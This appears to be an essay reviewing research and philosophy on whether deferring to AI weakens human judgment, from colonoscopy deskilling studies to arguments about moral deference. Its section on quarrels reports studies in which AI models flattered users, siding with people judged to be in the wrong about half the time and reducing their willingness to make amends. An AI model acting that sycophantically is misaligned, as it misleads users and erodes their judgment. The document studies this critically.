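Nobody has followed people for several years to see whether relying on AI made them less wise. Researchers have instead tested other abilities after people used AI, including spotting growths in the bowel, working out fractions and making up after a quarrel. Some of these are much closer to practical wisdom than others, and the best-known study tested the one furthest from it, spotting bowel growths.

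### Spotting polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, particularly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after four Polish centers began using AI in some colonoscopies, the rate in those done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

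*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study's design. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Once the centers had it, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. The fall of 6 percentage points had a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

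The study had no comparison group of centers that never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the rate.

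Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centers that had started with higher rates, and they took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But centers with unusually high rates at the start would tend to fall back toward the average anyway.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that three months could undo decades of experience and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less over the image when using this kind of software, perhaps because they were waiting for it to show them where to look. A doctor could drop such a habit fairly quickly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these are so rare that the study could easily have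 missed a difference.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

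| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, and the less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost vanished after adjustment for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The trial makes a large and lasting loss less likely, but it could have missed a moderate one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. This trial had no comparison group either, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, including one who did only 14.

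The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is only partly reassuring, since few hospitals that like the software will give it up. If it suddenly failed, their doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

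Medical reviewers have been cautious. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the loss of unaided skill as a "signal", meaning that the evidence for it comes from a single study or from study designs that leave room for other explanations. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent.

Aristotle compared practical wisdom to perception, so it is relevant that people may look less carefully when they expect help. The accountant might similarly stop noticing things about her colleagues if she assumed that software would flag anything important. A polyp is either there or not, and a laboratory can identify it, but she would get no such confirmation that she had seen her colleague's situation correctly.

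### Reasoning without AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem and were not penalized for wrong answers.

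| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI helped weak participants pass this test. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

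How people used the AI in the second experiment may have mattered a great deal. About 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. All of them had done about equally well on the pretest. This fits the view that deferring is worse for people than heeding, but participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had it and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group who never had it, although both had worked unaided. People who ignore an AI are therefore probably more capable or more determined to begin with, and people who ask it for answers may be less so.

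The skipped problems suggest that people lost some practice and also some willingness to try, which was part of Danaher's worry about agency. Liu and colleagues think that unaided work may feel harder after a few minutes of instant answers. They tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the effect might wear off within hours. They also cite two longer studies from 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version designed to tutor them did less harm. Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse afterward.

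A widely reported survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University is weaker evidence, though its subjects were doing their real jobs. Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that 319 people who use AI at work gave more than 900 examples of tasks they had done with it and said how much critical thinking each had involved. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. Despite the article's title, the survey did not test anyone's skills. Someone who thinks less about a routine email because she trusts the AI to write it may think as well as ever about other things. People may also trust AI more with tasks that need little thought.

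There is not much other evidence. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, looked specifically for studies of harm and found 584, but only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Some of the best experiments on AI also stop too early to show a loss. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, did not test whether people went back to saying "I don't know" once the AI was gone.

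The randomized experiments are good evidence that getting answers from AI can leave people worse at a task soon afterward. But fraction problems are very different from the accountant's problem. Grimm holds that wisdom has a place only where no formula settles the question, and every problem Liu and colleagues set had a correct answer.

### Willingness to make up after a quarrel

Apologizing to a friend is much closer to practical wisdom, because a person first has to see that she was partly to blame. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models thousands of questions and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided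 that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had acted as someone from the forum had, and read a reply that either endorsed the behavior or agreed with the forum's criticism of it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with an AI that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings compared with the non-sycophantic one.

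| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real past conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either rating. People who considered the adviser objective were affected more. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives a possible reason for the results: the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

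The effect was smallest for people's real conflicts, where willingness to repair dropped by about half a point on a seven-point scale. These experiments also had no group that went without AI, so some of the gap may have come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize than they would have been on their own, rather than from sycophantic replies making them less willing. Nobody checked who was at fault in the conflicts people recalled, so some of those who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

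A later result somewhat supports this doubt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several points of view and took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

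Sycophancy could damage people's judgment by depriving them of correction, which deference need not do. In Grimm's example, Smith wrongly believes that his marriage is a loving one. He would be worse off if a chatbot agreed with him than if he deferred to one that told him to ask his wife.

The "dependence" in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to what people said about using the AI again. They rated the sycophantic AI as more trustworthy, rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more inclined to use it again. Small effects might add up if people did return, but one conversation cannot show whether they would return.

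### Testing wisdom before and after

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing whether deferring to AI weakens judgment. In their main study, participants had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. The conversations were about personal matters where bad advice could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers measured intellectual humility, or willingness to admit that one might be wrong, before and after. At the end, the sycophantic and neutral groups differed in humility by only 0.01 standard deviations, although the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

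This is mildly reassuring about sycophancy, at least over three weeks. But comparing two kinds of AI cannot show whether using either one affects humility, since both could have had the same effect. Humility is also only one part of wisdom, since a person might readily admit that she could be wrong about her colleague and still not know what to do about him.

There seems to be no study that measures wise reasoning or moral judgment as a whole before and after sustained use of AI. Psychologists do have tools for one. Justin Brienza, Igor Grossmann and others developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, whose 21 items cover five habits of thought, as *Awe and Wise Reasoning* describes:

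1. considering other people's perspectives;
2. recognizing that the situation may change and could unfold in several ways;
3. recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge;
4. looking for a compromise or resolution;
5. viewing the events as an outside observer would.

The scale's items are tied to a particular situation because people often reason more wisely about some problems than others. People's scores two years apart correlate at only 0.48. Some of this instability is measurement error, but people's wise reasoning also seems to change. *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* tracked young adults and found that their wise reasoning changed significantly over time. Differences between people made up 56% of the variation, and the rest was within the same person over time. So if relying on AI made people reason less wisely, their scores on such a scale could in principle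 fall.

It might not mean that people had become less wise in Aristotle's sense. The scale relies on people's own ratings of how they think, and it correlates only weakly with other tests of wisdom (0.19 to 0.39). It also doesn't measure whether a person's goals are good, so a con man could score high if he carefully considers his victim's perspective, allows for changes of plan and views himself as an outsider would. Researchers at the University of Birmingham's Jubilee Centre have tried to measure phronesis more directly, using a model that includes noticing what is morally important, weighing conflicting virtues, having an idea of a good life and regulating one's emotions. But a questionnaire still provides only limited evidence of how someone acts when a colleague's job is at stake.

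AI use could also distort the results of these tests. Chatbots often recommend seeing the other side and admitting uncertainty, so people who use them might learn to say they do these things without judging any better. A good study would therefore have people judge unfamiliar cases without AI. It could leave important facts out of a case and record which ones each person asked about, since someone who has stopped noticing what matters would ask about fewer of them. Raters who did not know who had used AI would then assess the answers.

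The study would also need to randomly assign people, perhaps new managers, to get verdicts from an AI, get only questions from it, or work without it. It should test them at the start, at the end and again a few months after they stop using the AI, because the colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to tell a lost skill from a temporary habit. The group without AI would be needed to detect no-skilling in beginners.

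Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 about 1,600, plus extra people to allow for dropouts.

### Conversations that improve judgment

AI can also be used to make people think harder. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), 400 people talked with an AI, half of them about intellectual humility. The AI explained the idea to this half, asked how it applied to various situations, and then had them come up with their own. The other half had an unrelated conversation of the same length.

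Humility rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale among the people who discussed humility and by 0.07 among the others. The difference is moderate by the standards of such research (0.46 standard deviations), and it was just as large two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that a person's score had to change by about 0.78 points before they could be confident the change was more than measurement error. By this test, 14.5% of the people who discussed humility improved, compared with 4.5% of the others.

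The finding is notable because courses lasting weeks have often failed to make people humbler. But participants rated their own intellectual humility just after a conversation that taught them what it is and why it is good. Some may have given higher ratings because they knew what the researchers hoped for, though this explanation is less plausible for the ratings they gave two weeks later. Nobody tested whether participants went on to make better decisions.

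In the program, the AI asked questions and left the thinking to the participants, while people who defer want an answer. Few people use chatbots this way unless someone arranges it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three kinds of AI and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best. So Yang and Vallor have some evidence that AI can strengthen judgment, but it comes from a program a researcher designed for that purpose.

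### A model of practice and forgetting

Nobody has measured how fast practical wisdom grows or fades, so no one can say how much deference is too much. A simple model can still show what the answer depends on. All its numbers are invented, and it treats judgment as a single skill scored from 0 to 1.

Suppose that each decision a person makes herself closes a small fraction *a* of the gap between her present skill *S* and perfect skill, and that she forgets a fraction *f* of her skill every month. If she makes *p* decisions herself each month, her skill stops changing when what she gains equals what she forgets:

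*ap*(1 − *S*) = *fS*, so *S* = *p*/(*p* + *k*), where *k* = *f*/*a*.

The number *k* is how many decisions a month it takes for skill to settle at half. It is large if people forget quickly or learn little from each decision. The table shows where skill settles for someone who faces 20 decisions a month, for three values of *k*.

| Share deferred | Decisions made herself | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
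|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With *k* = 2, occasional deference does almost no harm. She could defer on 11 of her 20 decisions and lose only a tenth of her skill. The harm grows once she makes only about *k* decisions herself, because each further one she gives up then reduces her skill far more. If *k* is 10, she loses a quarter of her skill by deferring on half of her decisions. If people learn almost nothing from making moral decisions, as the lack of feedback might suggest, *k* could be 100, and she would have little skill to lose.

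#### Which decisions she hands over

So far, the model has given every decision equal weight as practice. But people probably learn more from deciding whether to report a friend than from deciding what to give a charity caller. If two of her 20 monthly decisions are hard and provide 80% of her practice, those two count as 16 average decisions and the other 18 together count as four. With *k* = 2, handing over all 18 easy decisions would leave her at 16/18, or 0.89, while handing over only the two hard ones would leave her at 4/6, or 0.67.

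Deferring on the hardest 10% of her decisions would therefore do more damage than deferring on the other 90%. By the earlier rough estimate from the chat logs, the average Claude user asks for personal guidance slightly less than twice a month. That would hardly matter if the questions were ordinary, but it might matter a great deal if they were about the hardest decisions of the month. There would also be more reason to worry about a person who takes only her serious problems to a chatbot than about one who asks it everything.

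#### Who does the deferring

An average deference rate of 5% could mean that everyone defers on one decision in 20, in which case everyone's skill settles at 0.90. Or one person in 18 could defer on 90% of decisions while the others never defer. The average skill would then be 0.89, so the two cases would look almost the same in a study of the whole population. But the people who deferred would have a skill of only 0.50, and a researcher would have to find and test them separately to detect this.

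#### How long she has been practicing

The model also shows why age matters. Suppose people forget 2% of their skill a month and each decision closes 1% of the gap, so *k* is again 2. The table compares an experienced adult who starts deferring on 90% of her decisions with two beginners who start with no skill, one of whom also defers on 90%.

| Time | Adult, defers on 90% | Beginner, defers on 90% | Beginner, never defers |
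|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 5 years | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The skill of both the adult and the beginner who defer moves toward 0.50, but their situations are very different for the first year or two. The adult can rely for some time on what she already knows, and her decline in the first three months is so small that it would be hard to detect in a study as long as the Polish one. Within months, the beginner who defers is far less skilled than the one who doesn't, even though his own skill keeps rising.

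If Aristotle is right that people do not forget practical wisdom, *f* is zero and the adult loses nothing, however much she defers. The case for protecting beginners would still hold, because after a year the beginner who defers would have reached about 0.21, while the one who never deferred would have reached 0.91.

The model may overstate how much deferring weakens judgment, because it leaves out anything people learn from the decisions they hand over. If reading a chatbot's reasons taught the adult a quarter as much as deciding for herself, deferring on 90% of decisions would leave her at 0.76 instead of 0.50. In the model, every decision she makes herself also improves her, which may be too optimistic. Aristotle thought that bad practice makes people worse, and someone who always decides selfishly might learn more by following good advice for a while.

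### Children and novices

Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support, and Cheng and colleagues report that nearly a third of American teenagers have had "serious conversations" with AI instead of with people. Neither figure measures how many defer to it. A fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot how to apologize to a friend may learn something about apologizing, and children have always relied on other people's judgment before developing much of their own. But good parents and teachers gradually stop supplying the answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that current AI systems rarely withhold help so that the user can learn.

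Novices may also get stuck in a cycle of deferring, which the model leaves out. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports interviews with software engineering students about their reliance on AI. Students who felt unprepared let the AI make decisions, and this made them rely on it more. Some described an emotional toll afterward. Others kept their judgment or reclaimed it by drawing on their own knowledge and experience. So the students with the most to learn may have been the least able to stop deferring. The students' own accounts cannot show that AI caused the problem, and decisions about software are rarely moral ones.

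The Norwegian doctors are a more hopeful case, because the less experienced ones found more polyps with the software and did no worse after they stopped using it. But they had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the software only marked possible polyps on the screen, so the doctors still decided what was a polyp and whether to remove it. A child who asks a chatbot what to do has no such training. In Žnidarič and colleagues' review, research on older technologies included many studies of children and adolescents, but the research on AI dealt almost exclusively with adults and university students.

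## When to defer and how to use advice without giving up judgment

People routinely follow a phone's directions or take a pharmacist's word about a dose without worrying about it. Many philosophers think taking someone's word about right and wrong is different, but they disagree about why, and a few see no difference. If deferring to a better moral judge is a fault in itself, improving the AI will not remove that fault. Otherwise, better decisions may be worth some loss of practice.

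### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Someone asks it whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering and believes the answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this even if moral questions have objective answers and the app is known to be reliable.

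The problem also arises when people defer to their own past beliefs, so distrust of the adviser cannot fully explain it. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife was called Lanie, he can sensibly believe it again. It would be stranger for him to decide that abortion is wrong just because he learns that he once thought so.

Howell accepts that people should sometimes defer on moral questions. Children must defer to become moral agents, and an adult who could find the answer only with great difficulty may almost always do better to defer. He claims only that it would be better still to know the answer without deferring, which is not generally true of street directions.

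Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Deferring about the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can feel pain, seems harmless. Having a priest work out what one's own values imply, for instance when honesty conflicts with honoring one's parents, is somewhat more troubling. Howell is most troubled by adopting a basic value just because the priest holds it. He adds that people can act on advice without believing it, like a man who wears the shirt his wife recommends but has no opinion about whether it suits him.

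One explanation of what is wrong is that people who defer lack moral understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the reason that the act is wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason in another case;
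5. give the right reason when told that the act is wrong;
6. give the right reason in another, similar case.

If the accountant understood why she should speak to her colleague first, she could also work out whether to still do so if he had stolen far more. A chatbot can give her a verdict in a second, but Hills thinks she can acquire these abilities only through practice. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, so a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth.

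Hills thinks some people should exercise the moral judgment they have, while others would do better to find a trustworthy adviser and do what they are told. In the same way, a temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to imitate her.

Howell objects that a lack of understanding cannot fully explain what is wrong with deferring. He imagines Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain what either theory implies about any case, but he has to ask the app which theory is true. Ursula has no theory and cannot explain herself well, but she reliably feels and does the right thing. Sam passes Hills's test and Ursula does not, yet Howell admires something in Ursula that Sam seems to lack. He concludes that deferring is a problem because it leaves a person's beliefs cut off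 from her character. Someone who learns from the app that she should give to charity may believe it and still feel only the loss of the money.

Hills replies that this need not last. A belief someone takes from an adviser can come to fit with her other beliefs and motives, and a belief from her own intuition can be just as isolated. On Hills's view, a reliable AI could help by explaining its answers and giving people cases to practice on. On Howell's view, a person who had mastered the explanations would still need to come to care about the right things.

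### Would a real expert make a difference?

Sarah McGrath uses the oddness of moral deference to challenge moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out her puzzle as an argument:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
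3. Deferring to them does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

Nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him so, but it seems odd for John to believe that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him so. McGrath's puzzle concerns "pure" moral deference, in which the adviser does not simply know more facts or have a clearer head. Nobody finds it strange when a teacher who has been annoyed with a disruptive student all semester lets a colleague with a clearer head grade the student's paper.

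The paper's own explanation is that moral deference seems suspicious because it means deferring to an equal. If so, people would have no reason to be suspicious of deferring to an AI they knew to be a better moral judge than they are. Howell would disagree, since he thinks something is wrong even with deferring to an app known to be reliable. But on either view, people have little reason to defer on pure moral questions to a chatbot that nobody has shown to be a better moral judge.

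David Enoch defends deference more directly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and is sometimes required. Suppose the accountant would get 80 out of 100 such decisions right and an adviser would get 95 right. If she insists on deciding for herself, she will make 15 more mistakes than the adviser would, and her colleagues will suffer for many of them.

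Enoch still thinks there is something "fishy" about deferring, and his explanation is that people who defer may lack the emotions that usually go with moral judgments. Someone who knows bullying is wrong only because they were told so may not feel the anger about what happened to a particular child that someone who sees why it is wrong feels.

Enoch's principle applies only when other things are equal, and losing practice can make them unequal. Suppose deferring on those 100 decisions lowered the accountant's accuracy from 80% to 70% on 200 others she had to make alone. She would avoid 15 mistakes on the first group but make 20 more on the second. Under Enoch's principle, she should then keep deciding for herself at least some of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a duty to avoid wronging people can also be a reason to practice.

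Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any general problem with relying on others' moral judgment. She points out that people do it whenever they take moral advice. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to seek more money from the richer set of parents. A girl might ask someone whether her friends are teasing or bullying a classmate. Self-interest could bias the couple, and loyalty could bias the girl. The person giving advice might also be better at noticing what matters. For example, someone who grew up with many siblings may be better at noticing unfairness.

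Sliwa thinks the cases that make deference look bad are bad for other reasons. In one, a man in an expensive suit sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save her. It is alarming that he doesn't know the answer, but since he doesn't, it is good that he asks.

Sliwa's reasons for taking advice apply less well to chatbots than to friends. A chatbot has no stake in the wedding, but it hears only the couple's side and may be sycophantic, so asking it could reinforce their bias. It may also be no better than they are at seeing what is fair. Sliwa compares learning to spot unfairness to learning to read X-rays, which takes many examples, and she thinks advice can help people learn. But a trainee has normally looked at an X-ray before asking a supervisor about it, and she would learn much less if she only read the supervisor's reports.

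None of these philosophers gives a good reason to condemn a single act of deferring to a better judge. Howell, the most worried of them, faults the person rather than the act. But a habit of deferring seems worth avoiding if it leaves someone without understanding, or without the feelings and motives that usually go with it.

### Heeding a superintelligence

Tsai and Ku proposed a compromise in 2024. They consider the hardest case for anyone who wants people to keep deciding, a perfect superintelligence that far surpasses humans in all kinds of thinking and poses no danger to them. Their argument involves three principles, which say roughly the following:

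- Fulfillment: people need to exercise their reason to flourish, so they should exercise it as much as possible.
- Deference: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it whenever feasible.
- Heeding: we should exercise our own reason as much as possible and also pay careful attention to the superintelligence's opinion.

Tsai and Ku think the principle of fulfillment underlies Eisikovits and Feldman's argument. They take the principle of deference from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked how people could choose values for a superintelligence when their own ideas about values might be badly confused. They think heeding preserves what is right about both principles. A person who heeds the superintelligence forms her own judgment, studies its opinion and the reasons for it, and compares that opinion with her own. If they differ, she looks for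 her mistake and leans toward the superintelligence's view where it is clearly the better judge.

A critic could call this wasted effort, since thinking about a correct answer does not make it more correct. Tsai and Ku reply that people jog for the exercise, even though there are faster ways to travel. But jogging slows down only the jogger. If a hospital committee spent a day working through a decision that the superintelligence got right at once, the delay might harm a patient.

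The compromise also has to work when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose they both answer yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, then when they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 99%. In 1,000 decisions, the AI is wrong 10 times, and she is right in 8 of those cases. She is wrong in 198 of the cases the AI gets right. They therefore disagree 206 times, and the AI is right in 96% of those cases.

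If she always sides with the AI, her choices will be the same as if she had never thought about them. To do better by sometimes overruling it, she has to be very good at telling when it is wrong. If she catches half of its 8 mistakes but also overrules it in more than 4 of the 198 cases where it is right, she will do worse than if she had always deferred. The last column of the table shows this limit for AI systems of different accuracy.

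| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 decisions | AI right when they disagree | Share of its right answers she can afford to overrule when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 260 | 69% | 22% |
| 99% | 206 | 96% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 201 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

So if the AI is nearly always right, heeding leads to almost the same choices as deferring, and if the AI is perfect, the choices should be identical. But the person may still have different reasons for them. Suppose the 99% accurate AI's explanations convince her in 150 of the 206 disagreements, and she follows it without understanding why in the other 56. She would then defer on 56 decisions, while someone who always defers would do so on all 1,000. She would also learn from the disagreements where she had gone wrong, which people seldom find out about their moral decisions. This is the best case for Yang's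 claim that working with a machine can cultivate wisdom.

In the remaining 56 cases, heeding becomes deference, unless she uses Howell's distinction between acting on advice and believing it. She could follow the AI's recommendation, because it is so likely to be right, but keep thinking about why. This would keep her from treating the question as settled, though it would not give her moral understanding.

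The case for both overruling and checking AI is stronger with the systems people actually use. No one has established that chatbots are right about 99% of hard moral questions, and it is not clear how anyone would. Chatbots are also trained largely on what people have written, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of ours. If a chatbot's answers reflect a prejudice the user also holds, their answers will match, and comparing them will not reveal the prejudice.

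### Deciding whether to defer

The argument for deferring is strongest when someone else would suffer from a mistake. A person choosing how to spend her own free time can risk choosing badly and learn from it, but a doctor deciding who gets an organ has no right to practice her judgment by risking harm to patients if a better judge is available.

Before deferring to an AI, a user has to know that it is a better judge than she is. Checking a moral expert's record seems to require already knowing the right answers, a difficulty Howell discusses. He suggests that people can test an adviser on questions they are good at and then trust it on others, or rely on what other people say about its record. A chatbot's user can also ask the same question twice, the second time listing the considerations in a different order or telling the story from the other person's side. She should not defer to a verdict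 that changes, and one that stays the same is only mildly reassuring, because an adviser can be consistently wrong.

The case for deferring also depends on whether the person will need the skill again. A new manager who lets a chatbot decide how to handle her first complaint about a colleague will soon face another. Someone settling a relative's estate may never do it again, although she may learn something about fairness that she can use elsewhere.

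Finally, she may have to justify the decision to someone. If a ward ethics committee recommends ending a patient's treatment, the family can reasonably ask why, and "the system recommended it" gives them no reasons they can question. To answer them, the committee needs most of the abilities on Hills's list, even if the system is excellent. But sometimes a person can justify the choice to defer, like the teacher who let a colleague grade the paper because he was too annoyed to be fair.

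These considerations can conflict, as in this case. A woman's 84-year-old father lives alone and has fallen twice in a month. He wants to stay in his house. She lives nearby, has a job and two children, and has slept badly since the second fall. A care home has offered him a room and wants an answer by Friday. Her brother, who lives abroad, thinks their father should stay where he is.

She can ask a chatbot what home care costs, how to make the stairs safer and what help the local authority offers, and confirm the important answers with the people who provide these services. She loses little practice in judgment this way. She may also learn that the decision is her father's if he is still capable of making it, in which case she can only decide how much help to offer and how hard to try to persuade him. His doctor can help establish whether he is capable, which a chatbot can't do because it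 has never met him.

Her own judgment may well be biased toward the care home, which would end her nightly worry, or against it, out of guilt. So she has the same reason as Sliwa's couple to want an outside opinion. But if she tells the chatbot that her father is stubborn and her brother never helps, it may just agree with her. She could describe the situation again as her brother would and see whether the chatbot gives the same advice.

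Before she asks for a recommendation, she writes down that she would accept the room, because another fall could kill her father. Suppose the chatbot suggests a two-week trial stay instead. She realizes that she had been treating the decision as permanent, and that her father could find out what the home is like without giving up his house. She now has her own reason for the trial, and she would keep it even if the chatbot later recommended something else.

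Suppose instead that the chatbot insists her father's wishes outweigh the danger, and she cannot see why. She should not defer to it on that point, because she has no evidence that it weighs such things better than she does, and she will have to explain the decision to her father and brother. She will probably also face harder decisions about his care in a year or two. She would do better to ask her father what he dreads about the home. If he says he would have to give up his dog, she has learned something important that was missing from what she told the chatbot.

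If he phoned her at three in the morning, feverish and confused, she should do what the emergency service told her and think about it later. She would be deferring mainly about medicine, the service would know far more about that than she does, and a delay could harm him.

### Judging first

The daughter made her own judgment and then compared it with the AI's, as Tsai and Ku recommend. The trial with 50 analysts offers weak evidence for this approach, since the agent had somewhat less influence on analysts who had already taken a side. But those analysts still switched more often than not when the agent disagreed, so forming an opinion first doesn't protect a person much if they give it up easily.

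Judging first also helps less when the AI agrees. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. If the chatbot had told the daughter to accept the room, she might have taken this as confirmation and never thought of a trial stay. She can reduce this risk by not telling the chatbot her view until it has answered, since a sycophantic chatbot might repeat it back to her. If its answer matches her view, she could also ask for the best case against it.

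The main drawback of having people record a judgment before seeing the AI's is the time it takes, and some may just write down anything. A supervisor could discourage this by sometimes asking for the reasons behind the first judgment, but that takes the supervisor's time too.

### Advisers that ask questions

Some philosophers think AI should question people instead of telling them what to do. Lara and Deckers propose this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) as an alternative to using biotechnology to make people more moral, which they consider dangerous. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara argues that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teachers, but only if it strengthened people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves instead of directly influencing what they do.

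Nautilus contrasts this assistant, known as SocrAI, with systems that learn a user's values and then recommend the best course of action. Those systems involve what Howell calls derivative deference, in which the adviser works out what the user's own values imply. SocrAI would instead help the user improve her judgment through dialogue. If the daughter said her father would be safer in the care home, it might ask what he would be safe from and what he would lose.

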